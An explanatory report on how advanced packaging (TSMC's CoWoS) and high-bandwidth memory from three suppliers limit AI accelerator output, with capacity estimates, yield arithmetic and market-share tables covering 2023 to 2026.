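# Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as limits on AI chip supply

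## How an AI chip is assembled and what can limit output

An AI accelerator is a processor used to train and run AI models. Its package contains a logic die, which does the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data and deliver it fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Advanced packaging joins these pieces so closely that they work almost as one chip. The research group Epoch AI lists three critical inputs for chips such as Nvidia's H100 and B200: logic dies, HBM, and CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the packaging process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for most leading AI chips.

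Logic chips, memory and packaging each depend on separate production lines, and a shortage of any one holds up the rest. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls AI chip production a binding constraint on the growth of computing power for AI. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so more of any other input adds nothing. This section follows Nvidia's H100 through production to find what limits the supply of chips. The H100, announced in 2022, is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but its design is well documented and its successors are made in much the same way.

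### From logic wafer to finished package

TSMC cuts logic dies from logic wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. The H100's die measures 814 mm², has 80 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 4N process, part of its 5 nm family (NVIDIA, 2022). The factory builds the circuitry in layers, each with its own round of light exposure, etching and deposition. *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from ECIA, the American trade body for electronic components, estimates 1 to 1.5 days per layer and about 100 layers for a 5 nm chip, which would take 14 to 21 weeks. This estimate doesn't account for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which TSMC uses at this node and which reduces the number of steps, so an H100 wafer probably takes less time.

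Test machines then probe the dies, a saw separates them, and only the working ones go on to packaging. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 50 to 85% as typical for advanced processes, with lower yields for large dies. The H100's die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The memory comes from another company. An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies (DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers) on a base die that handles communication with the processor. The H100 has room for six stacks. In the 80 GB version, only five sites hold working stacks, and a blank piece of silicon can fill the sixth to support the package structurally (SemiAnalysis, *AI Capacity Constraints*). The memory maker SK hynix tests each stack before packaging because a defective one would take up expensive space in the package, according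 to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Logic die and memory meet on the interposer, the thin wiring layer that connects them. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, set out the steps for the version of CoWoS that the H100 uses:

1. TSMC takes a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes partway through it and fills them with copper. It then lays down several levels of wiring and tops them with tiny copper pillars capped in solder. This wafer is the interposer, many copies side by side, and it contains no transistors at all.
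2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks onto the interposer wafer. An oven melts the solder and fixes them there.
3. Resin flows into the gaps under the dies and hardens. A second helping of resin encases the dies, and a polishing step flattens the top.
4. The wafer goes upside down for grinding until the interposer is only about 100 micrometres thick, which exposes the far ends of the copper-filled holes. Larger solder bumps go on there.
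5. A saw cuts the wafer into individual assemblies, and each one goes onto a package substrate, a small multilayer board that carries power and signals to the server's circuit board.

The industry measures this work in CoWoS wafers, meaning a 300 mm wafer's worth of packages going through these steps. A CoWoS wafer is the same size as a logic wafer but has little else in common with it. People confuse the two, and the difference matters for the calculations later in this report.

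After assembly, the packages go through more testing. In a film Nvidia showed in May 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), each package of the later Blackwell generation runs under stress for several hours in an oven at 125 °C.

### Why an ordinary package will not do

Most chips use cheaper packaging methods, but an AI accelerator needs too many wires for them. Each HBM stack of the H100's generation exchanges data over 1,024 parallel lines, sixteen times as many as a standard DDR5 memory module. The H100's five stacks therefore need 5,120 data lines, which matches the ten 512-bit memory controllers in NVIDIA's specification. Power, ground and control also need connections. Shilov (2023), in *HBM4 in Development, Organizers Eyeing Even Wider 2048-Bit Interface*, counts about 3,982 solder bumps under a single HBM3 stack, spaced about 55 micrometres apart. At that count, an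 H100 has nearly 20,000 memory bumps.

A circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, and according to SemiAnalysis, neither can a package substrate. The wiring fits on silicon because the factory patterns the interposer with the same kind of lithography it uses for chips. TSMC's *CoWoS* describes copper lines less than a micrometre wide.

Graphics cards use a cheaper memory called GDDR, which has fewer wires and runs each one faster. But faster signals are harder to keep free of distortion and use more energy per bit. HBM avoids both problems by using many comparatively slow wires and sitting very close to the logic die, with connections a few millimetres long instead of the centimetres typical of GDDR. Stacking the memory directly on top of the logic die would shorten the connections further, but SemiAnalysis ruled that out in 2023 because of heat and cost.

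### How long it takes

| Stage | Approximate time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafer fabrication | up to 14–21 weeks, probably less for an H100 | 100 layers at the pace ECIA gives |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 weeks | Epoch AI; ECIA gives 4–8 weeks for assembly and test of chips in general |

HBM production runs in parallel, but the stacks have to be on hand when packaging starts, about eight weeks before the finished chip ships.

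These numbers are rough. Epoch AI places logic fabrication 16 weeks before shipment in one analysis, but its *Methodology* uses 10 weeks, counted from when the wafer is complete. In *Nvidia’s Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) give a fictitious example of an H100 order that Nvidia places in March and books as revenue in July, four to five months after production starts. That time includes mounting the chips on modules and boards, and they say the individual steps generally go faster. A reasonable working estimate is four to six months from blank wafer to finished chip, with packaging and its tests taking the last two months.

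Extra packaging capacity can increase shipments within about two months if the dies and memory are already available. If production of the logic wafers has yet to start, the increase takes at least twice as long.

### The smallest input sets the output

Every package needs all three inputs, and a surplus of one cannot stand in for another. Convert each input into the number of finished packages it could support over some period, and output is the smallest of the three:

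packages = min(logic, packaging, memory)

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Logic supports | Packaging supports | Memory supports | Finished packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 200,000 | 130,000 | 160,000 | 130,000 |
| Packaging doubles | 200,000 | 260,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Memory then grows by half | 200,000 | 260,000 | 240,000 | 200,000 |

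Packaging limits output at first, leaving enough logic dies for 70,000 packages idle. Doubling the packaging lines raises output by only 23%, because memory becomes the limit after the first 30,000 packages of new capacity, and the remaining 100,000 go unused. Once the memory makers expand, the supply of logic dies becomes the limit. A factory owner who doubles capacity in response to the original shortage can therefore end up with underused lines while customers still complain of shortages.

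The first row roughly describes 2023, when TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5 nm capacity, according to SemiAnalysis, because demand for phones and PCs was weak. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could package them, and TSMC kept them in a die bank, a store of nearly complete wafers, until the later stages caught up. A growing die bank is good evidence that logic is not what limits output.

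The rule applies to all the supply available in a given quarter, including stock from earlier quarters. A company with a large die bank, or store of dies, can therefore ship more chips for a while than its new logic wafers would allow.

Chips also differ in how much of each input they use, so no single package count describes an industry that makes several designs on the same lines. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that Nvidia's B100 and B200 need a larger interposer per chip than their predecessors, so each wafer yields fewer interposers. These differences matter for export policy. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) uses the constraints on chip supply to assess whether making Nvidia's older H200 for Chinese buyers would divert chips from American buyers. Under the smallest-input rule, an H200 displaces another chip only if both use an input that is in short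 supply.

### From wafers to chips

Analysts usually know packaging capacity in wafers and want to know it in chips, or the reverse. Epoch AI converts with this formula:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Nvidia's film describes 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks going onto one interposer wafer. A B200 uses two of those dies, so a wafer holds 16 packages with eight stacks each. Epoch AI models the B200's packaging yield as 65 to 95%. Making 100,000 good B200s would take about 6,600 CoWoS wafers at 95% yield and 9,600 at 65%. The *Methodology* puts yield at 95 to 99% for the older variant of CoWoS that the H100 uses.

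Packaging yield also affects how many logic dies and how much memory each working chip requires. When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside can't be recovered because they are soldered down and surrounded by hardened resin. At a yield of 80%, making 100 good packages takes enough dies and HBM for 125. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's 192 GB of memory costs around $15 per GB, or $2,880 per chip. At an 80% yield, the memory cost per working chip rises to $3,600.

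For this reason, Epoch AI also divides by packaging yield in its formulas for logic wafers and HBM. A higher packaging yield raises all three package counts in the same proportion, so, unlike most other improvements, it raises output whichever input is binding.

Testing dies and memory stacks before assembly catches most faulty parts, but not all. In 2024, a problem with Nvidia's early Blackwell chips was discovered only after packaging. According to the bank Morgan Stanley, as reported by Wccftech (2024), scrapping those units wasted CoWoS capacity and HBM3E, the memory generation of the time, when both were already scarce.

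### Did 10,000 wafers mean 600,000 GPUs?

A widely read 2023 estimate converted wafers to GPUs incorrectly. In *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands*, Shilov (2023) cited a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that TSMC would process an extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia that year. Shilov assumed "60-ish" A100 or H100 chips per wafer and estimated about 600,000 additional GPUs.

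The H100's interposer has to be at least as large as the silicon that sits on it. The logic die takes 814 mm², and six memory sites at 11 × 11 mm, the footprint that Epoch AI uses, take another 726 mm², for a total of 1,540 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 45 such interposers if they could tile the circle with no gaps. Using the slightly smaller 10 × 11 mm footprint that SK hynix gives for earlier HBM raises that maximum only to 47.

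Real interposers are bigger than the minimum. The H100's interposer spans multiple reticles, according to *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors* (Shilov, 2023). A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, 858 mm². Two reticles make 1,716 mm², close to the roughly 1,700 mm² that Casas reported for an interposer TSMC developed with the chip designer Broadcom to hold logic and up to six HBM stacks. If the H100's interposer is two reticles side by side, measuring 33 × 52 mm, a wafer fits about 32 of them in straight rows with a 3 mm margin at the edge.

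Blackwell provides a rough check on how far the actual number of packages per wafer falls below the limit set by area. Its two dies of about 800 mm² each and eight memory sites take up 2,568 mm², which would allow 27 packages per wafer, but Nvidia's film implies 16. Applying the same ratio to the H100's limit of 45 gives about 27. Blackwell uses a different variant of CoWoS, so the ratio may not apply exactly, but both methods give roughly 30 packages per wafer. Ten thousand extra CoWoS wafers would then have yielded about 300,000 H100s, half the article's figure, before any losses in packaging.

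The figure of 60 does match the number of H100 logic dies on a logic wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's 814 mm² gives 86, and losses around the circular edge reduce that to somewhere in the sixties. At Epoch AI's general range for die yield, between 30 and 51 of 60 dies work, so one logic wafer supplies enough H100 dies to fill one CoWoS wafer, and sometimes most of a second.

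## 2023 to 2026: the packaging shortage and its partial easing

In August 2023, Nvidia could not make A100s and H100s fast enough. Charlie Boyle, the vice president for its DGX systems, said packaging was holding up production, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). He said that Nvidia had not misjudged demand and that TSMC was making enough wafers.

A month later TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, agreed. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," he told Nikkei. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected new capacity to relieve the shortage in a year and a half. *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years* (Shilov, 2023) also reports a slightly more hopeful forecast from the chief executive, C.C. Wei, who thought the pressure would ease towards the end of 2024 as CoWoS capacity doubled.

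Boyle had an obvious reason to blame a supplier, but Liu accepted the blame with nothing to gain from it. Both accounts are also consistent with that year's idle 5 nm lines and die bank.

### Why TSMC had so little capacity

CoWoS was about a decade old in 2023, but it had served a small market of supercomputer parts and other specialised chips. Then demand for generative AI rose sharply. TrendForce estimated that TSMC would reach 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2023, nearly 50% more than at the start of the year, which implies a starting point of about 8,000.

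TSMC made far more advanced logic wafers than it could package with CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped 347,000 wafers from its 5 nm family in the first quarter of 2024, or about 116,000 a month, while its CoWoS capacity averaged perhaps 18,000 wafers a month. One logic wafer yields enough H100 dies to fill roughly one CoWoS wafer, so H100 orders could fill TSMC's CoWoS capacity while using only about a sixth of its 5 nm output.

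In mid-2023 TrendForce thought advanced packaging capacity might grow by 30–40% in 2024 if the equipment arrived, but TSMC's CoWoS capacity more than doubled that year.

A new packaging line needs clean-room space, tools for steps such as bonding and grinding, and a steady supply of substrates and resins. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for tools at seven to nine months or more. A tool that TSMC orders in July 2026 would therefore arrive in early 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and test it. New buildings take longer. In 2023 TSMC announced a packaging plant costing nearly $2.9 billion, which was rumoured to open in 2027.

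By April 2026 the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

Outsourced packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor offered similar technology in 2023, and TrendForce reported that Nvidia was discussing the work with several possible suppliers. But these firms had less reason to expand than TSMC did. Shilov explains that a mistake on an ordinary package ruins one chip, while a mistake on a package with four logic dies and eight memory stacks can destroy parts worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. An outsourced firm takes that risk without earning much on the parts. TSMC also sells the logic wafers, so extra packaging lets it sell more of its main product.

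### Capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, so every figure below is an outside estimate. Epoch AI took its year-end ranges from the trade site SemiWiki and from TrendForce. The 2026 forecast comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which cites the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News. Chen's figure for 2027 comes from market talk. The 2028 plan comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an English summary of an article from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

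| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | about 8,000 | implied by TrendForce |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (forecast) | TrendForce |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (market talk) | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 (reported plan) | AsiaAI.FYI |

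The one official figure that allows a check comes from TSMC, which forecast at its technology symposium in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by 19, from 8,000 wafers a month to about 150,000. Reaching 200,000 would take growth of 90% a year, which is consistent with the forecast but well above its minimum.

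Estimates for the end of 2026 have risen a lot. In 2025 the research arm of the trade newspaper DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month, partly because it expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to slow. The middle of the latest range is almost 50% higher. Epoch AI's methodology uses 90,000–110,000. Forecasters have underestimated the expansion at least twice, in 2023 and in 2025, so the numbers for 2027 and 2028 could also be too low, although a shortage of tools could just as well delay the expansion.

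TSMC is also developing CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the round wafer with rectangular panels. Packages are rectangular, so a lot of area is wasted at the edge of a round wafer, and the waste increases as packages grow. TrendForce reports targets of mid-2027 for pilot production and 2028 to 2029 for full-scale mass production, which is too late to help with the present shortage.

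### From CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L

The totals in the table combine different versions of CoWoS. The H100 uses CoWoS-S, whose interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes such interposers up to about 3.3 reticles in area. The B200's two logic dies and eight memory stacks would cover about three reticles even with no gaps between them, which is close to that limit.

CoWoS-L, the version that the B200 uses, replaces the single large piece of silicon with an interposer made mostly of moulded resin and layers of copper wiring. Small silicon bridges inside the resin carry the densest connections, which run between the two logic dies and between logic and memory. These bridges are easier to make than one huge interposer, and the package can keep growing. Assembly is harder, though, because the bridges must line up with the dies above them and because resin, copper and silicon expand by different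 amounts when they heat up. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom* describes how larger packages have to withstand such stresses without warping.

Yields were low when Blackwell production started in 2024. Epoch AI credits a mask change with solving the problem by late that year. A mask is the stencil a lithography machine uses to print one layer of a chip, so Nvidia had to wait for newly processed wafers to get dies with the corrected layer. It also had to scrap some packages.

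Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS-L yields improved through 2025 but stayed below those of CoWoS-S. By May 2026, CoWoS yields had passed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). A line whose yield rises from 80% to 98% produces 22% more good packages with the same tools and materials, but a count of wafers per month does not include this gain.

Larger packages reduce the number that fit on each wafer. A CoWoS wafer holds about 30 H100 packages but only 16 B200s. TSMC's capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 in 2025, but Blackwell largely replaced the H100's generation in Nvidia's production, so the number of packages Nvidia could get from a given share of TSMC's lines may hardly have risen that year. The number of logic dies did rise, because each B200 contains two.

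### What Epoch AI's component study found

Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset estimates who used the packaging lines and how full they were, which capacity figures alone do not show. It covers the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI's calculation starts with the number of chips of each type that the designers sold, then adds unsold chips using inventories and write-downs from company accounts. To account for the eight weeks between packaging and sale, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It then converts the chips into CoWoS wafers and divides the total by TSMC's capacity, which it interpolates linearly between year-end estimates.

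By this method, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter, then was 86% in the third and 84% in the fourth. Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), gives the later share as roughly 80–85%, slightly different from the 83–86% in the methodology.

Nvidia used 53% of CoWoS supply in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its use doubled from about 187,000 wafers to 377,000, but its share rose much less because TSMC was expanding almost as fast. JP Morgan's estimate for Nvidia in 2024 is very close, at 192,000 wafers. The two estimates differ more for Google in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers for Google alone, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. Some of that gap may be chips that Broadcom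 makes for other customers.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity may have peaked. Morgan Stanley expects it to fall in 2027 and AMD's to rise, because AI agents are increasing demand for AMD's processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

### Was packaging really the limit?

Epoch AI calls packaging the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. The four companies' 98% share is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since they could also have used almost all the output if capacity had been built to match their demand. Showing that packaging was the binding constraint requires evidence that more packaging would have produced more chips. There is such evidence for 2023, when Liu admitted that TSMC was turning away a fifth of demand and logic dies were waiting to be packaged. Epoch AI's data begin in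 2024, so they provide no further evidence about 2023.

For late 2024, the supporting evidence is mostly Wei's repeated statement that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. This is good evidence that TSMC's customers were queuing for packaging, but it doesn't show whether they could have got enough memory for many more chips.

The 98% is also imprecise. If it rests on the middle of the estimated capacity range for the end of 2024, using the top of the range would lower it to 92%, and using the bottom would raise it to an impossible 105%. Epoch AI calls its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile, because a meaningful share of its model runs with different plausible inputs had the four designers using more packaging than existed. The drop later in 2025 looks more reliable. Varying capacity in the same way for the fourth quarter's 84% gives a range of 78–90%, which doesn't overlap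 with the range for a year earlier.

The remaining 14–17% includes other designers' chips and model error as well as unused capacity, so the lower share does not prove that TSMC had spare capacity. The figure also combines CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needed, remained in short supply. Packaging for Nvidia's newest chips may therefore have stayed scarce through the year, even though the overall figures showed some slack.

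Some of the scarce packaging capacity went into chips that Nvidia could not sell. In April 2025, new US export restrictions blocked the sale of 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a GPU of the H100's generation that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI dates the packaging of most of these chips to between October 2024 and February 2025, when capacity was tightest in the data. If an H20 package is as big as an H100's, they used more than 20,000 CoWoS wafers, nearly a tenth of TSMC's capacity over the two quarters that include those months.

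Liu's 2023 forecast fits these numbers well. The year and a half he predicted ended in March 2025, and the four designers' share fell in the next quarter. But demand kept growing, and customers faced shortages again in 2026.

### How short was packaging in 2026?

Accounts from 2026 describe CoWoS as scarce but differ on how scarce. The CNAS report on chip supply quotes SemiAnalysis's judgment that it was tight but easing. In June institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TrendForce.

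Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies, gave a higher number in the New York Times article *How a Niche Technology Became a Choke Point for A.I.*, estimating that CoWoS production was about 30% short of demand. Parekh quotes the article at length in *AI: Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*. The Times article came out in late June, when Taiwan's Central News Agency covered it in *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). On 16 July Wei, by now chairman as well as chief executive, called TSMC's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

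Much of what these sources say is compatible. Wei was describing the situation in July, while SemiAnalysis and the investors were also describing where it was heading, and a gap that shrinks from 20% to 10% is still a shortage. Wei was answering a question about a competing packaging technology from Intel, and TSMC has an interest in telling investors that its lines are full. But TrendForce notes that Wei has welcomed competitors' packaging capacity because it could help TSMC sell more wafers, so his remark was probably not just a sales pitch.

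The sources disagree mainly on whether the shortfall is 20% or 30% of demand. Suppose TSMC could process about 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month in June, halfway between the estimates for the two year-ends. Customers would then have wanted 125,000 a month if TSMC met 80% of demand, or 143,000 if it met 70%. Even the smaller shortfall, 25,000 wafers a month, is more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. As a share of demand, though, it is the same as the shortage Liu described in 2023, and capacity has grown roughly eightfold since then.

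Neither number comes with a published calculation, so there is little basis for choosing between them. In *How AI is Impacting the Supply Chain Ecosystem for Semiconductors*, Jones also forecast a 15–20% shortage of wafers at 5 nm and below in 2026. Jones's shortage figure is higher for packaging than for advanced wafers, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the wafer forecast covers phones and PCs as well as AI chips.

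The investors' forecast of a 10% gap by December is optimistic. If TSMC reached 130,000 wafers a month and met 90% of demand, demand would be about 144,000, only 15% more than their June estimate implies. By comparison, Nvidia's use of CoWoS doubled from 2024 to 2025. The forecast is more plausible if outsourced packaging firms add the 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity that the same report expects. TrendForce's own analysts expect the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

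Later reports show little sign of relief. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September, along with TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers. On 27 October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described capacity as strained and put delivery times for equipment at up to eight months. TSMC had not confirmed the reported 20% increase, which is unlikely to shorten the queue much even if it goes ahead. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up about 16% of what the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, so the increase would raise their component costs by only about 3%.

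*'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in December Wei confronted the heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials about the shortage of computing power. This time he complained that TSMC had no wafers to spare because there were too few chipmaking tools.

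## From 2025: memory from three companies becomes the tighter limit

Memory ran short before logic wafers did. As TSMC added packaging lines in 2025, the HBM needed to fill them became harder to get, and Epoch AI calls memory the main bottleneck of that year. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

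HBM starts as DRAM wafers. The factory builds memory cells much as it does for a laptop's memory, but it also etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power through the finished stack. Grinding then removes most of the wafer from the back, leaving a few tens of micrometres of silicon and exposing the far ends of the vias.

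A saw separates the dies. The maker stacks those that pass testing on a base die, usually eight or twelve high, and then tests the whole stack. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next, and resin between the layers holds the stack together and helps heat escape.

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to CNAS. Its vias and the circuits for its many data lines take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also adds losses, because one bad layer can ruin a stack of good dies. If each layer had a 97% chance of being attached without a fault, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work, and 69% of twelve-layer stacks.

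Unless memory makers build more factories, each extra gigabyte of HBM they produce reduces their output of ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers by three or four gigabytes.

### More memory in each chip

| Chip | HBM | DRAM layers in the package | HBM per logic die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 40 (five stacks of 8) | 80 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 48 (six stacks of 8) | 141 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 64 (eight stacks of 8) | 96 GB |
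| B300 | 288 GB | 96 (eight stacks of 12) | 144 GB |

A B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, partly because it has two logic dies in one package instead of one. Memory per logic die rose only 1.8 times. Nvidia was also making far more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 90% in 2025. Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%. Its HBM use grew from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, so Nvidia accounted for more than 90% of the growth. TrendForce similarly estimates Nvidia's 2025 share at 68%.

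Memory also became a larger share of the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. The likely ranges are 48–56% and 60–67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain. The ranges overlap if the costs of all components are uncertain, but a rise is still much more likely than not.

### The December 2024 export limits

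Some of the jump in the four designers' share came from the loss of other buyers. In December 2024 the US government restricted HBM sales to China, including sales of stacks made in South Korea. Chinese companies stocked up first. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip uses four stacks, so that was enough for about 1.75 million chips.

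Buyers other than the four designers bought about $2.65 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024, or 36% of the market, but only $940 million, or 15%, in the next quarter. The market shrank by about $1 billion between those quarters. The four designers' share rose from 64% to 85%, but by subtraction their purchases grew only about 15%, from roughly $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

Epoch AI argues that the export limits redirected a meaningful amount of supply to American designers. The shift probably took time, because the December stacks were mostly HBM2E, an older generation that Nvidia's newest chips could not use. In *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, LaPedus quotes the research firm Counterpoint as saying that restricted exports to China hurt Samsung in the first half of 2025. If American customers had been ready to take Samsung's output at once, the restrictions would have hurt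 it less.

By the last quarter of 2025 the four designers were taking 97% of HBM, up from 85% at the start of the year. Epoch AI warns that this figure is sensitive to its assumptions about inventories. As with packaging a year earlier, a high share also can't prove a shortage. Nvidia's actions in 2026 are better evidence of one.

### Making chips with less memory

In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more eight-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, for its Rubin chips, which succeed Blackwell. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) gives heat and packaging yields as reasons, as well as the availability of memory.

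A Rubin GPU normally has 288 GB of HBM4. With eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, it would have 192 GB, and the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has also tested versions of next year's Rubin Ultra with 192 GB and 256 GB, after announcing up to 1 TB. Nvidia probably wouldn't consider giving up a selling point of its best product if it could buy enough memory.

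However, the change uses more stacks for the same amount of memory, so it requires more base dies and adds work for the stacking and testing lines.

### Three suppliers, more evenly matched

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each maker's share of HBM revenue. The last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares, a standard measure of concentration. A monopoly would score 10,000 and three equal companies 3,333.

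| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,760 |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,110 |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,170 |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,250 |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,910 |

The fall in the concentration score from about 4,760 to 3,900 is equivalent to going from 2.1 equal-sized suppliers to 2.6. Buyers depend less on SK Hynix than before, but no new supplier has entered the market, and with only three the score cannot fall below 3,333. The score is calculated from sales, so it doesn't show whether any of the three has spare capacity.

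Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. But Bernstein bases its estimates on regional export statistics, and its growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter. Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix sold one and a half times as much as Samsung that quarter. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still puts SK Hynix ahead in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027.

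### HBM4 as a test of substitution

A chip designer can't simply switch to another maker's HBM, because the customer has to test and approve each supplier's stack. This process, called qualification, has to be repeated for each generation, and HBM4 is an example of how it can go wrong.

*英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存* (钟, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on 5 June 2026 that all three makers had qualified to supply HBM4 and were in production. Less than three weeks later, however, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described uneven progress. Samsung had finished validation first and had begun shipping. SK Hynix had trouble synchronising signals at the interface, which delayed its mass production to the third quarter. Micron was keeping most of its capacity on the previous generation, HBM3E.

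Reports in July contradicted this. SK Hynix had started volume shipments to Nvidia at the end of June, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia had so far bought only evaluation samples from Samsung, according to *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports* (Wang, 2026), published two days later. These reports cite unnamed industry sources, and it's hard to tell which company was ahead that summer. But they consistently indicate that a supplier can pass a test or announce mass production well before it delivers much to Nvidia.

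Samsung's 12-point gain in the second quarter doesn't prove that one maker can quickly fill in for another. Counterpoint notes that most HBM revenue that quarter still came from HBM3E, so few of the sales behind Samsung's gain can have replaced SK Hynix's missing HBM4.

SK Hynix moved the capacity it could not use for HBM4 to ordinary DRAM, so its delay reduced the total supply of HBM as well as its own share. Samsung could make up some of the difference because it had a working product and room to expand. But SK Hynix supplies half the market, so Samsung and Micron together would have to double their output to replace it entirely. Samsung aims to double its own HBM shipments in 2027, according to TrendForce, which suggests how long such an increase would take.

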